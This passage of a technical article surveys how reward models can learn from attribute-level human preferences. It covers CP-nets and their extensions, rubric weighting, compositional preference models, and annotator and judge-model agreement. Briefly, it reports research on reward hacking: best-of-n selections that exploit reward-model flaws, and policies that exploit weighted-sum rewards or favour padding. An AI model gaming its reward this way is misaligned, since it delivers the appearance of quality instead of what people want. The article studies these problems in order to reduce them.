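If an attribute can have two parents, two opposite settings may miss them, because changing both parents at once can leave the preference unchanged. The algorithm then needs settings that cover all four combinations of values for every pair of other attributes. For ten attributes, six settings are enough, which makes 60 questions in the first stage. Wherever the answers disagree, a halving search finds one parent. The algorithm then splits the answers by that parent's value and looks for disagreements within each group to find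 any second parent. The network can have at most 17 arrows, so the searches add at most 68 questions, for a total of at most 128. The teaching dimension implies that no method using only single-attribute pairs can guarantee success with fewer than 60 questions.

In an earlier algorithm by Koriche and Zanuttini, the person also looked at a complete proposed network and gave a counterexample if it was wrong. Alanazi and colleagues avoid this step because they doubt that ordinary users could check a whole network.

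### When answers are missing or wrong

These totals assume that the annotator answers every question correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also consider annotators who sometimes reply "I don't know" and annotators who sometimes give the wrong answer. In both cases, they assume that repeating a question gets the same reply, so asking again doesn't help.

The solution is to ask about neighboring pairs, which involve the same attribute in a setting that differs from the original in one other attribute. With ten attributes, every pair has nine neighbors. If the attribute has at most two parents, at most two neighbors can have a different correct answer, because only changing a parent can affect the preference. The algorithm takes a majority vote among the nine answers.

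The vote is guaranteed to work if no more than four of the nine answers are missing. Wrong answers are more damaging, and the theorem allows only one in each group of nine, although two would still leave a majority of five to four. Wrong answers also require more questions. The algorithm can detect a missing answer and ask about the neighbors only then, but it can't detect a wrong one, so it has to replace every question with nine, which raises the limit from 128 questions to 1,152.

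The guarantee also requires the faulty answers to be spread out. If all 128 answers that bear on one table row are missing, nothing can recover that row. With no limit on the number of parents, a row may depend on a single pair, so one missing answer can make the network impossible to learn.

Human mistakes may well be concentrated in this way. An annotator who misunderstands "if the answer gives a warning" could answer wrongly wherever that condition applies. Most neighboring pairs would then share the mistake, so the majority vote would confirm it.

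### Learning from arbitrary pairs

Two real responses rarely differ in only one attribute, so it would be convenient to learn a network from whatever comparisons are available. Allowing other comparisons can't increase the number of questions a learner needs, since it could still choose pairs that differ in one attribute, but the computation required is an obstacle.

A learning program has to check whether a candidate network agrees with the annotator's answers. With arbitrary pairs, this can require a slow search for a chain of improving flips. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof by Dimopoulos and colleagues that this check is NP-hard even if each attribute has a small, fixed number of parents and the pairs differ in at most two attributes. Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can efficiently learn such networks from arbitrary pairs, even if it only has to be approximately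 right with high probability. Efficient algorithms exist for pairs that differ in only one attribute.

Alanazi and colleagues expect these pairs to be easier for people as well, though they don't test this intuition. A shopper may struggle to choose between two laptops that each have a feature the other lacks, but not between two that differ in one feature.

Developers can also ask fewer questions without breaking responses into attributes. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's score for each candidate response. They then choose whole-response comparisons that balance reducing this uncertainty against refining the ranking of strong candidates. They report that this method made better use of a limited number of comparisons than standard RLHF when fine-tuning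 a small language model. A fair test of attribute questions should therefore measure them against well-chosen whole-response comparisons as well as random ones.

### An early test with learned rewards

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the chain search by learning a numerical reward instead of a network. In its main example, mushroom foraging, the annotator says which of two mushrooms is better, then which one has the better size, which one has the better color, and so on. The answers about size and color are preferences about one attribute of an existing pair.

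The method assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of separate rewards for each attribute:

R(a) = θ₁r₁(a₁) + θ₂r₂(a₂) + … + θₙrₙ(aₙ).

Here aⱼ is the value of attribute j, rⱼ is the reward for that value, and θⱼ is the attribute's weight. Training minimizes a joint loss:

loss = (1 − β) × holistic loss + β × attribute loss.

The holistic loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for the overall choice. The attribute loss applies the same penalty to each attribute's reward and adds up the results. Peng and colleagues tried several values of β, and 0.5 worked best.

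The second term separates the two candidate reward models in the medicine example, which a single holistic choice could not do. One model rewards warnings and the other penalizes short answers. Suppose the annotator who chose the long answer adds that it is better on warning and dosage detail, and that the short one is better on length. With every weight set to 1 and β at 0.5, the joint loss is 1.01 for the model that rewards warnings and 1.51 for the one that penalizes short answers, so the same pair of answers now favors the former.

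In the second part of the method, the annotator describes in words what mattered to the choice, and the program assumes that every attribute left out was irrelevant. It then creates new training pairs by swapping the values of those attributes between the two options while keeping the same winner. With six attributes and only one mentioned, a single comparison can produce 31 extra pairs.

If the medicine annotator mentions only the warning, this produces three new pairs. In one of them, a long answer with a warning and no dosage detail beats a short answer with dosage detail and no warning. The annotator's four all-else-equal statements did not cover that trade-off, so the program has added a preference the annotator never stated. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by exchanging only values that appear in the original pair, because they think an attribute may be irrelevant in one comparison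 and matter in another.

The inference can still be wrong, because people often give the reason that decided a choice and omit other considerations. The annotator might mention only the warning but still prefer the shorter answer when both options include a warning. The extra pairs would then train the reward model to ignore length, which is the kind of specification error that attribute questions are supposed to prevent.

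In the mushroom experiments, each mushroom had six attributes with three possible values. Peng and colleagues simulated perfect answers from reward functions in which six, three, or one of the attributes mattered. Adding either attribute preferences or the inference from silence let the reward model learn from fewer pairs of mushrooms than holistic comparisons alone required. Using both worked best, and the advantage was largest when only one attribute mattered.

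These results are measured in pairs of mushrooms. An annotator who gives a preference about every attribute answers seven questions per pair instead of one, so the experiments do not show that the method needs fewer answers in total.

The flight-booking experiment used 20 reward functions and eight attributes, including price, airline and number of stops. The descriptions came from an existing dataset of people's wordings of such functions, for example "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant attributes. Although the descriptions were untidy, the full method again learned a more accurate reward from fewer examples than holistic comparisons did.

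Peng and colleagues then tested how much effort each type of question took, using 36 people, 12 per type. Compared with people who gave only holistic comparisons, those who also gave a preference about every attribute took longer and reported more difficulty and frustration. The group that also described what mattered showed no significant increase in any of these, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a formula instead of reporting their own tastes, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

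The linear reward is a serious restriction. In the medicine example, a weighted sum over the three attributes must give dosage detail a single weight, so it can't express the annotator's conditional preference. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into attributes, as when someone prefers footballs to basketballs. Their method also needs a list of attributes in advance, and they note that swapping an attribute such as toxicity between two texts may be difficult.

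### Asking about conditions and gaps

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a later robotics paper, addresses some of these limits by handling attributes whose importance depends on the situation. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off. A person is shown two situations and asked in which one the robot better respects a particular attribute, or whether the two are equal. The program uses the answers to adjust how the attribute is measured in each context, then learns a linear reward from ordinary preferences. A weighted sum of the adjusted attributes can express some conditional preferences that a weighted sum of the original ones can't.

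In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude an initial stage of 100 questions when context affected one attribute, or 300 when it affected three. The competing methods received as many initial questions of their own. The advantage was smaller when context affected three attributes.

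Twelve people also used the method to teach the program their own preferences. Their ratings of the result leveled off between 50 and 100 questions per attribute, far more than a yes/no attribute with one parent would need. Distances vary continuously, so the program has to learn a whole curve instead of the two rows of a preference table. It also couldn't reuse one person's answers for everyone. Six participants broadly agreed about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations.

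*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reduces the number of questions by asking only about what earlier teaching left unclear. A person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying coffee past a laptop. The program then identifies which attributes the demonstrations taught poorly and chooses pairs of movements that differ in those attributes. It can also tell the person which attribute to focus on. In simulations without that instruction, choosing pairs this way improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setup.

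In a study with 12 people, both the choice of pairs and the instruction to focus improved the learned reward, and the instruction also reduced the workload people reported. But in simulations with one poorly taught attribute, rewards learned from focused answers improved quickly and then got worse. The answers showed what the person wanted from that attribute but not how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study was also unsure "how much to prioritize" the named attribute over the rest.

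## Trade-offs between attributes and where the weights come from

The annotator's four statements about medicine answers leave six pairs undecided. In one of these pairs, both answers give a warning, but one is long and includes dosage detail (WD¬L), and the other is short and omits it (W¬DL). The statement about dosage detail compares answers of the same length, and the statement about length compares answers with the same content, so neither applies to this pair.

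Ranking the pair matters even though a short answer with both a warning and dosage detail is clearly best. Dosage detail takes up space, so that answer may be impossible to write. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006) note in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* that constraints such as a budget often rule out the best option. A reward model can't leave the pair unranked anyway, because it gives every response a number.

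### How much is brevity worth?

Suppose an answer's content is worth 10 points if it has a warning and dosage detail, 7 if it has only a warning, 2 if it has neither, and 0 if it has only dosage detail. Short answers also earn a bonus. Any bonus above zero is consistent with all four of the annotator's statements. The table shows the results for the six open pairs.

| Long answer | Short answer | Scores with a bonus of 1 | Scores with a bonus of 4 | Short answer wins if the bonus exceeds |
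|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬W¬D¬L | ¬WDL | 2 to 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| WD¬L | W¬DL | 10 to 8 | 10 to 11 | 3 |
| W¬D¬L | ¬W¬DL | 7 to 3 | 7 to 6 | 5 |
| W¬D¬L | ¬WDL | 7 to 1 | 7 to 4 | 7 |
| WD¬L | ¬W¬DL | 10 to 3 | 10 to 6 | 8 |
| WD¬L | ¬WDL | 10 to 1 | 10 to 4 | 10 |

With a bonus of 1, the long answer wins every time. With a bonus of 4, two results reverse. The short answer with only a warning beats the long answer that adds dosage detail. A short answer with dosage figures and no warning also beats a long answer with neither, which the developers may not have intended. Above 10, every short answer beats every long one.

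The six thresholds divide the possible bonuses into seven ranges, each with its own ranking of the eight answers. The annotator's all-else-equal preferences are the same in all seven, so collecting more of them can't show which range is right.

### Statements of importance

One way to fill the gap is to ask which attribute matters more. Brafman and colleagues add such statements to CP-nets and call the result a TCP-net, for "tradeoffs-enhanced". Attribute X is more important than attribute Y if, whenever the person prefers x₁ to x₂,

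x₁y₁w > x₂y₂w

for any values y₁ and y₂ of Y and any values w of the remaining attributes. The definition applies only if preferences about X and Y don't depend on each other.

The statement "a warning is more important than brevity" settles four of the six open pairs in favor of the long answer, two directly and two through chains. The other two, which reversed in the table, remain open until the annotator adds that "getting the dosage detail right is more important than brevity." The annotator can't make a similar statement about warnings and dosage detail, because the preference about dosage detail depends on the warning.

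Which attribute matters more can also depend on the situation. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2002) gives the example of a traveler who cares more about the length of the journey than about the airline when they have a lecture the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

These statements are easy to make, but they don't specify how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. In a TCP-net, any improvement in the more important attribute outweighs any loss in the other. If length were measured in words, the statement about dosage detail would justify adding a thousand words to include a single useful figure.

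Several small losses can also add up to outweigh a larger gain. Suppose correctness is more important than tone and more important than brevity, and preferences about each don't depend on the other two. These assumptions don't determine whether a correct answer that is long and rude is better than an incorrect one that is short and polite. Brafman and colleagues leave out statements about more than two attributes because they doubt people would find such statements natural.

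### Numbers in the preference tables

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, keep the graph of a CP-net but put numbers in its tables. The value of an answer is the sum of one number for each attribute, which may depend on the attribute's parents:

u(W, D, L) = f₁(W) + f₂(D, W) + f₃(L).

In the medicine example, a warning could be worth 7. Dosage detail could be worth 3 if there is a warning, and leaving out the detail could be worth 2 if there isn't. With every other content entry at 0, the sums are 10, 7, 2 and 0, as above. A program can compare any two answers by adding three numbers for each, without searching for a chain of improving flips.

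The numbers must still be consistent with the all-else-equal preferences. Each attribute therefore has to dominate its children, meaning that a worse value of the parent must lower the score by at least as much as the resulting changes in the children can raise it. Removing the warning loses 7 points and gains at most 2, so the condition holds. If a warning added only 1 point, an answer with just a warning would score 1 and an answer with neither would score 2, which contradicts the preference for warnings.

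Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman expect people to supply the graph and the values within each table fairly easily. The trade-off weights that put the tables on a common scale are harder to supply, so the program narrows them down by asking questions. At each stage, it recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret across all sets of weights that fit the answers so far. Regret is the value a person loses by not getting the best available option.

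Suppose the bonus for brevity is between 0 and 5, and the choice is between WD¬L and W¬DL. The long answer scores 10 and the short one between 7 and 12. Choosing the long answer could lose up to 2 points and choosing the short one up to 3, so the program recommends the long answer. If a possible loss of 2 is too much, the program can ask the annotator which answer is better. The reply shows whether the bonus exceeds 3, which is enough to settle this choice. The annotator still compares whole answers, but the program has picked the pair to resolve a particular trade-off.

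### When a weighted sum is enough

An additive value function is simpler still. It is a weighted sum of separate scores, one for each attribute, like the linear reward in Peng and colleagues' mushroom experiments. Most rubrics use this form.

A weighted sum can represent someone's preferences only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. This requirement is stronger than independence for each attribute alone, because it also covers trade-offs. For example, if extra detail justifies extra length in a formal answer, it must do so in a casual one too. With three or more attributes that vary continuously, the requirement is also sufficient, given some technical assumptions.

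When outcomes are uncertain and the average score matters, a stricter condition called additive independence applies. The person must care only about how often each attribute value occurs, not about which values occur together. The medicine example violates it. Imagine two policies that write equally long answers:

- One gives both a warning and dosage detail half the time, and neither the other half.
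- One gives only a warning half the time, and only dosage detail the other half.

Both policies include a warning in half of their answers and dosage detail in half, so any weighted sum over the separate attributes gives them the same average. But under the content values above, their averages are 6 and 3.5. Treating warning and dosage detail as a single content attribute with four values solves this. The calculation with the brevity bonus did this, but it still assumed that brevity is worth the same whatever the content.

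Some attributes have to be merged into one even in a UCP-net. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give an example with two yes/no attributes whose four combinations are worth 9, 1, 2 and 8. For instance, a letter with a formal greeting and a formal closing might be worth 9, one with only the greeting 1, one with only the closing 2, and one with neither 8. The two parts should match, so the preference about each depends on the other. The weighted sum that best fits these values by least squares gives the greeting no weight, and rates letters with a formal closing 5.5 and the others 4.5. It therefore rates the letter with only the closing, worth 2, as highly as the letter with both, worth 9.

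### Weights that designers choose

In reward modeling, designers can set the weights themselves. The rubrics in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) give critical criteria a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4 and optional ones 1 or 2, with penalties of 1 or 2 points for errors and omissions. Other designers give every criterion the same weight, which is also a decision about trade-offs because it makes any two criteria worth more than any one.

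A language model can also choose the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the model compares the importance of criteria in pairs and revises inconsistent answers. The resulting weights predicted preferences between responses up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did. However, even ten criteria require 45 comparisons, and the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

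A weight also means little without the scale of the scores it multiplies. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge model's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. The criterion's influence on the average reward is its weight times this gain. If the gain is 20 points for warnings and 5 for tone, equal weights make warnings count four times as much as tone.

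When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores and equalize the gains, the judge ranked fewer groups of responses entirely correctly in five of six tests. In one test, the share fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. This happened partly because stretching the scores for a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors.

Even weights that reflect what people want may not suit training. *MatrixReward* (2026) notes that a criterion's importance to people can differ from its current usefulness for learning, and policies can also exploit a weighted sum.

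In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), the researchers decided the trade-offs by ranking kinds of response instead of picking numerical weights. They generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts so that the correct ranking was known in advance, then fitted linear weights to those rankings.

### Weights fitted to people's choices

Developers can also infer the weights from holistic comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose W¬DL over WD¬L with probability sigmoid(b − 3), where b is the bonus for brevity. This probability is about 12% if b is 1 and 73% if b is 4. Developers can therefore infer the size of the bonus, not just whether it exceeds 3, from the share of annotators who choose the short answer.

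Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, applied this idea to language models. They chose 13 attributes, including factuality, readability, repetitiveness and level of detail, and added the length of the response. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5-XL, scored each response on each of the 13 attributes. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale and fitted one coefficient per attribute by logistic regression:

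P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(λ₁(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + λ₁₄(r₁₄(A) − r₁₄(B))).

The reward for a response is the weighted sum of its attribute scores, where rⱼ is the score on attribute j and λⱼ is its fitted weight. As a baseline, Go and colleagues trained a standard reward model by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL on the same holistic comparisons.

Go and colleagues tested the models with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n makes it more likely that the chosen response exploits a flaw in the reward. To measure this over-optimization, they treated an existing reward model as the true standard and trained the other models on its preferences. They then checked whether the responses that the new models selected also scored well by that standard. The gap between the two scores grew with n for every model, but for the compositional models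 it was smaller and appeared at a larger n.

This is limited evidence against one form of reward hacking. The "true" standard was also a reward model, and the test selected among existing responses instead of training a policy. A trained policy might find exploits that never appear among 256 samples from an ordinary model.

In a separate test, each reward model selected the best of 16 responses, and the language model Claude 2 compared that response with a randomly chosen one. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the reward model's selection.

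| Reward model | HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) | SHP (forum questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, based on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models based on Flan-T5-XL. The compositional one was clearly better on HH-RLHF, but its advantage on SHP was smaller than the standard errors. The better results with GPT-3.5 are partly due to using a stronger language model for the scoring.

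With GPT-3.5's scores, the largest fitted coefficient was for "helpfulness", which is close to a holistic judgment, so it is unclear how far the method had broken that judgment down. The next largest were for sufficient detail and factuality. With Flan-T5-XL's scores, the largest was for an attribute about considering context. The coefficients therefore reflect one model's scores as much as what people value.

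Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) later automated the choice of attributes in *Dataset Featurization*. They had language models find attributes that helped to reconstruct the text of 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset. On HH-RLHF, 14 of these attributes predicted 65.5% of choices and 50 predicted 68.1%, compared with 68.9% for the original expert list. On SHP, 50 automatic attributes predicted 67.9%, compared with 65.9% for the expert list. But more attributes did not reliably lead to better selected responses. On SHP, the selected response won 55% of comparisons with 50 attributes, down from 68.5% with 14.

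### Can attribute feedback replace holistic comparisons?

The argument that all-else-equal feedback can't determine the weights is that a reward has to settle every trade-off between attributes, and all-else-equal preferences leave those trade-offs open. Attribute judgments don't settle them either, because they describe a response without weighting its attributes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can derive a preference between two responses from judgments on each criterion, but can't derive those judgments from the preference. The derivation works only because the rubric already contains the weights.

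This argument shows that developers need some information about trade-offs, but not that it must come from whole-response comparisons. They could instead ask people how important each attribute is, ask for weights directly, or let a designer decide. Each of these replaces evidence about how people choose with someone's opinion about how they should or would choose. That may be an advantage for a safety rule, but weights for length or tone are easy to get wrong, and whole-response comparisons provide a check on them.

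Developers may need only a few holistic comparisons, even if such comparisons are necessary. In the medicine example, a developer who already knows the four content values can find the right range for the brevity bonus with three well-chosen comparisons, provided the annotator answers accurately. Go and colleagues found that compositional models trained on separate sets of comparisons agreed consistently once each set contained more than about 500, while standard reward models remained inconsistent with so little data.

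In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) fitted 20 weights for each user from 50 or 64 choices. On new questions, the weighted sum predicted the preferred action of a fantasy character 69.4% of the time, against 63.9% for a fully fine-tuned reward model. For explanations written in different styles, the figures were 75.3% and 72.0%. The fine-tuned model had almost memorized its training data, scoring at least 96% on it. But with a different underlying language model, the two methods were nearly equal on the explanations, at 71.0% and 70.9%. GPT-4o simulated all the users, and those in the second test differed only in the expertise, detail and tone they wanted, so real people's preferences may not fit a short list of attributes as neatly.

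Learning the attributes can itself require a lot of data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, adapted a reward model to a new simulated user with about 30 comparisons. But the model had first learned its attributes from about 60,000 comparisons, labeled by simulated raters with different tastes. When it learned them without distinguishing between raters, refitting the weights for each user brought no clear benefit.

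The advantage of having few weights may also disappear as data accumulate. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised judge models' average agreement with reference labels from 66.48% to 71.97% by refitting attribute weights. Refitting beat fine-tuning when both used 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges when both used all the labels.

A weighted sum can't directly score an attribute that isn't on its list. If warnings are missing from the list and longer answers usually contain them, the fitted weight on length will include some of their value, and the reward will again favor padding. New whole-response comparisons can reveal this, especially if they include long answers without warnings. If annotators keep rejecting responses that the weighted sum ranks highly, the developer may need to add an attribute rather than only refit the existing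 weights.

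## Whether annotators agree more about attributes than about whole responses

A weight for dosage detail is useful only if annotators can tell which of two answers gives more detail about dosage. In principle, they should answer that question more consistently than "Which answer is better?", because they don't have to balance one attribute against another. Researchers have tested this on people and on judge models, and the results depend heavily on how they measure agreement.

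### Three ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same judgment, and some of it is due to chance. Suppose two annotators each say that 90% of answers about medicine are clear enough. Even if they apply the label at random, they will agree on about 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Chance-corrected measures take this into account. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

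κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement comes from how often each annotator gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If the two annotators agree on 91% of the answers, their kappa is only 0.5. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups.

Correcting for chance can make agreement look weaker. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.428. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

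Kappa can also mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In one quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0 because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance.

Ties are a particular problem when annotators compare whole responses. Five annotators who compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

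Repeat agreement measures whether the same person gives the same answer again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

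Inconsistency of this size limits how much different people can agree. If everyone had the same settled preference about each pair, but each answer matched it only 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, then two answers about the same pair would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether they came from one person or two. Disagreement at this level therefore doesn't prove that people want different things. Participants gave only holistic preferences, so the study doesn't show whether attribute judgments would have been more stable.

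### Twenty-one judge models and 87 attributes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues compared agreement about attributes with agreement about whole responses on a large scale. They separate perception (how a judge compares two responses on each attribute) from prioritization (how much each attribute counts toward the overall choice).

The researchers collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets and had 21 judge models choose the better response in each pair. The models also judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, warmth, verbosity and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute in a separate request, then repeated the request with the responses in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million requests. They left out an attribute judgment if the model's two answers differed or if it found no clear difference.

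They also asked seven people about 23 of the pairs. The table shows how often two judges agreed.

| Pairs | Judges | Agreement on the better response | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,013 | 21 models | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 11,524 that divided the models | 21 models | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 21 that divided the models | 7 people | 57.6% | 92.8% |
| 2 controls | 7 people | 100% | 84.7% |

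The 49.8% in the second row follows from how the researchers selected the pairs. They kept a pair only if at least a third of the models that picked a side chose the less popular response. If all 21 models pick a side, the vote must be between 14 to 7 and 11 to 10, which puts agreement between 53.3% and 47.6%. The 84.3% agreement on attributes is more informative, because it could have fallen sharply on these pairs but fell by only four points.

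Nineteen judge models split 8 to 11 over which answer was better in one pair about home workouts. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment about insight rated the first more insightful.

The human results are much weaker evidence. The researchers picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes of each. Participants chose the better response before they answered the attribute questions, so the first answer may have influenced the others. On the two control pairs, they agreed more about the winner than about the attributes. The study shows that people sometimes agree on attributes and disagree about which response is better, but not how often this happens.

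### How much the filtering contributes

The comparison is uneven. The models made each overall choice only once, so Cao and colleagues could discard inconsistent attribute judgments but not inconsistent overall choices.

Filtering out inconsistent answers raises agreement even when the questions are equally hard. Two of the imaginary annotators whose answers match a shared view 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions. If each annotator answers every question twice and only the answers that stay the same are kept, about 94% of the remaining answers match the shared view (0.64 / 0.68), and two annotators who both have an answer left agree 89% of the time.

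To check for this effect, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the first answer to each attribute question. They used 19 models, leaving out two small ones that tended to choose whichever response came second. On matched pairs, the models agreed 76.7% of the time about which response was better and 76.5% about attributes, so the advantage for attributes disappeared. A smaller advantage remained, with 81.0% agreement, for 20 attributes that the researchers had selected because models judged them consistently and often found a difference.

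The filter also removes most of the data. On the pairs that divided the models, two models both had a usable judgment for only 18.7% of the attribute comparisons. When the researchers instead counted "no consistent difference" as a third answer, average kappa was 0.491 for overall preferences and 0.425 for attributes. Two models may agree about which response is warmer whenever both report a difference, yet often disagree about whether the responses differ in warmth.

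Averages over 87 attributes also hide large differences between them. The next table uses the filtered judgments of the 19 models.

| Attribute | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement when the models chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Level of detail | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 71.9% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |

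Models agree about verbosity whether or not they prefer the same response, but their agreement about correctness drops by 25 points when they prefer different responses. Perhaps they prefer different responses because they disagree about which is correct, or a model that prefers a response may be more inclined to judge it correct. These figures don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, attribute questions are least reliable for some of the attributes that matter most.

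### Agreeing about length but not about its value

Annotators who agree completely about attributes can still prefer different responses. For example, two annotators may agree that one response is longer and more detailed than another, but choose differently if one of them values brevity more.

A third annotator, who enjoys long answers, would give the same attribute judgments as the other two. Cao and colleagues asked which response had more of an attribute, not how much of it the judge would prefer with everything else fixed. Their agreement figures therefore can't distinguish the third annotator from the others.

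Judge models hardly ever disagree about which of two responses is more verbose, but whether the more verbose response is usually preferred depends on the dataset. Choosing it matches 79% of the preference labels in Nectar, which come from AI models, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K, which come from benchmarks.

Judge models also differ in their priorities. When two models had both given consistent judgments on at least 20 attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. Weights fitted to each model's choices also differed. For example, empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma-3-27B, while following instructions had more weight than correctness for Gemma-4-31B. The weights still differed when the researchers replaced every model's attribute judgments with the majority's.

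Judge models appear to make different choices partly because they judge attributes differently, not only because they weight them differently. Predicting a judge's choices with another model's attribute weights lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%. Keeping the judge's own weights but using another model's attribute judgments lowered it to 73.9%. The two swaps aren't equally large changes, so they don't show which difference matters more.

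Changing only the priorities can still help. Agreement rose from 66.48% to 71.97% after the researchers kept each model's attribute judgments and fitted 87 new weights to three quarters of the reference labels from each dataset. All 21 models improved on the remaining labels, by an average of 5.49 points. The average gain was 3.99 points when RM-Bench was excluded, because clear differences in style made that dataset's labels easy to predict.

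Naming the important attributes in a prompt was usually less effective than fitting their weights. Four models received a rubric of the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. Refitting the weights of those same six attributes gave better results for three models and almost the same result for the fourth. A model that follows such a rubric still has to weight each attribute itself.

### When one impression affects every rating

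Asking about each attribute separately helps only if annotators judge each one independently. An annotator who likes the friendly tone of an answer about medicine may also rate its warning as clearer and its facts as more accurate. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on it to Thorndike in 1920. The paper gives the effect as a reason to have judge models assess one criterion at a time. If four ratings come from a single impression, a developer who adds them up counts that impression four times.

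Halo is hard to measure because good work is often good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied it in essay marking, where 12 judge models gave 977 Portuguese essays five scores each. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part of each score explained by the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge treats the criteria separately, the remaining errors should be uncorrelated. Their correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judge models.

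Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect. Among six of the cheaper models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Trained people show halo as well. On one set of English essays, judge models had a median correlation of 0.19, while the two human markers had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the models' median was 0.37, and the human markers had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had suggested that the models were worse, but it used different essays for models and people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

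The same study shows that consistent scores can still be wrong. Nine of the 12 models needed only one attempt to reach 0.80 on reliability, a measure of how closely a model would reproduce its own scores. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model came no closer to the human marks than a second trained marker did. The models also differed greatly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, their average marks were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although they all matched the human ranking about equally well.

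Annotators' experience may affect how well they separate attributes. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how experts, crowd workers, and two judge models scored summaries on four criteria. The experts' scores separated the criteria into two groups, and the judge models separated them about as sharply. The crowd workers came close to "scoring a single item four times". A developer who buys four attribute ratings from inexperienced annotators may therefore get little more than a single overall rating.

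Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested whether other attributes interfere with a judge model's scoring of a target attribute. They used human scores to separate texts that scored similarly on the target attribute and the others from texts that scored differently, such as a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong. A judge model that assesses the target attribute independently should match the human scores equally well in both groups.

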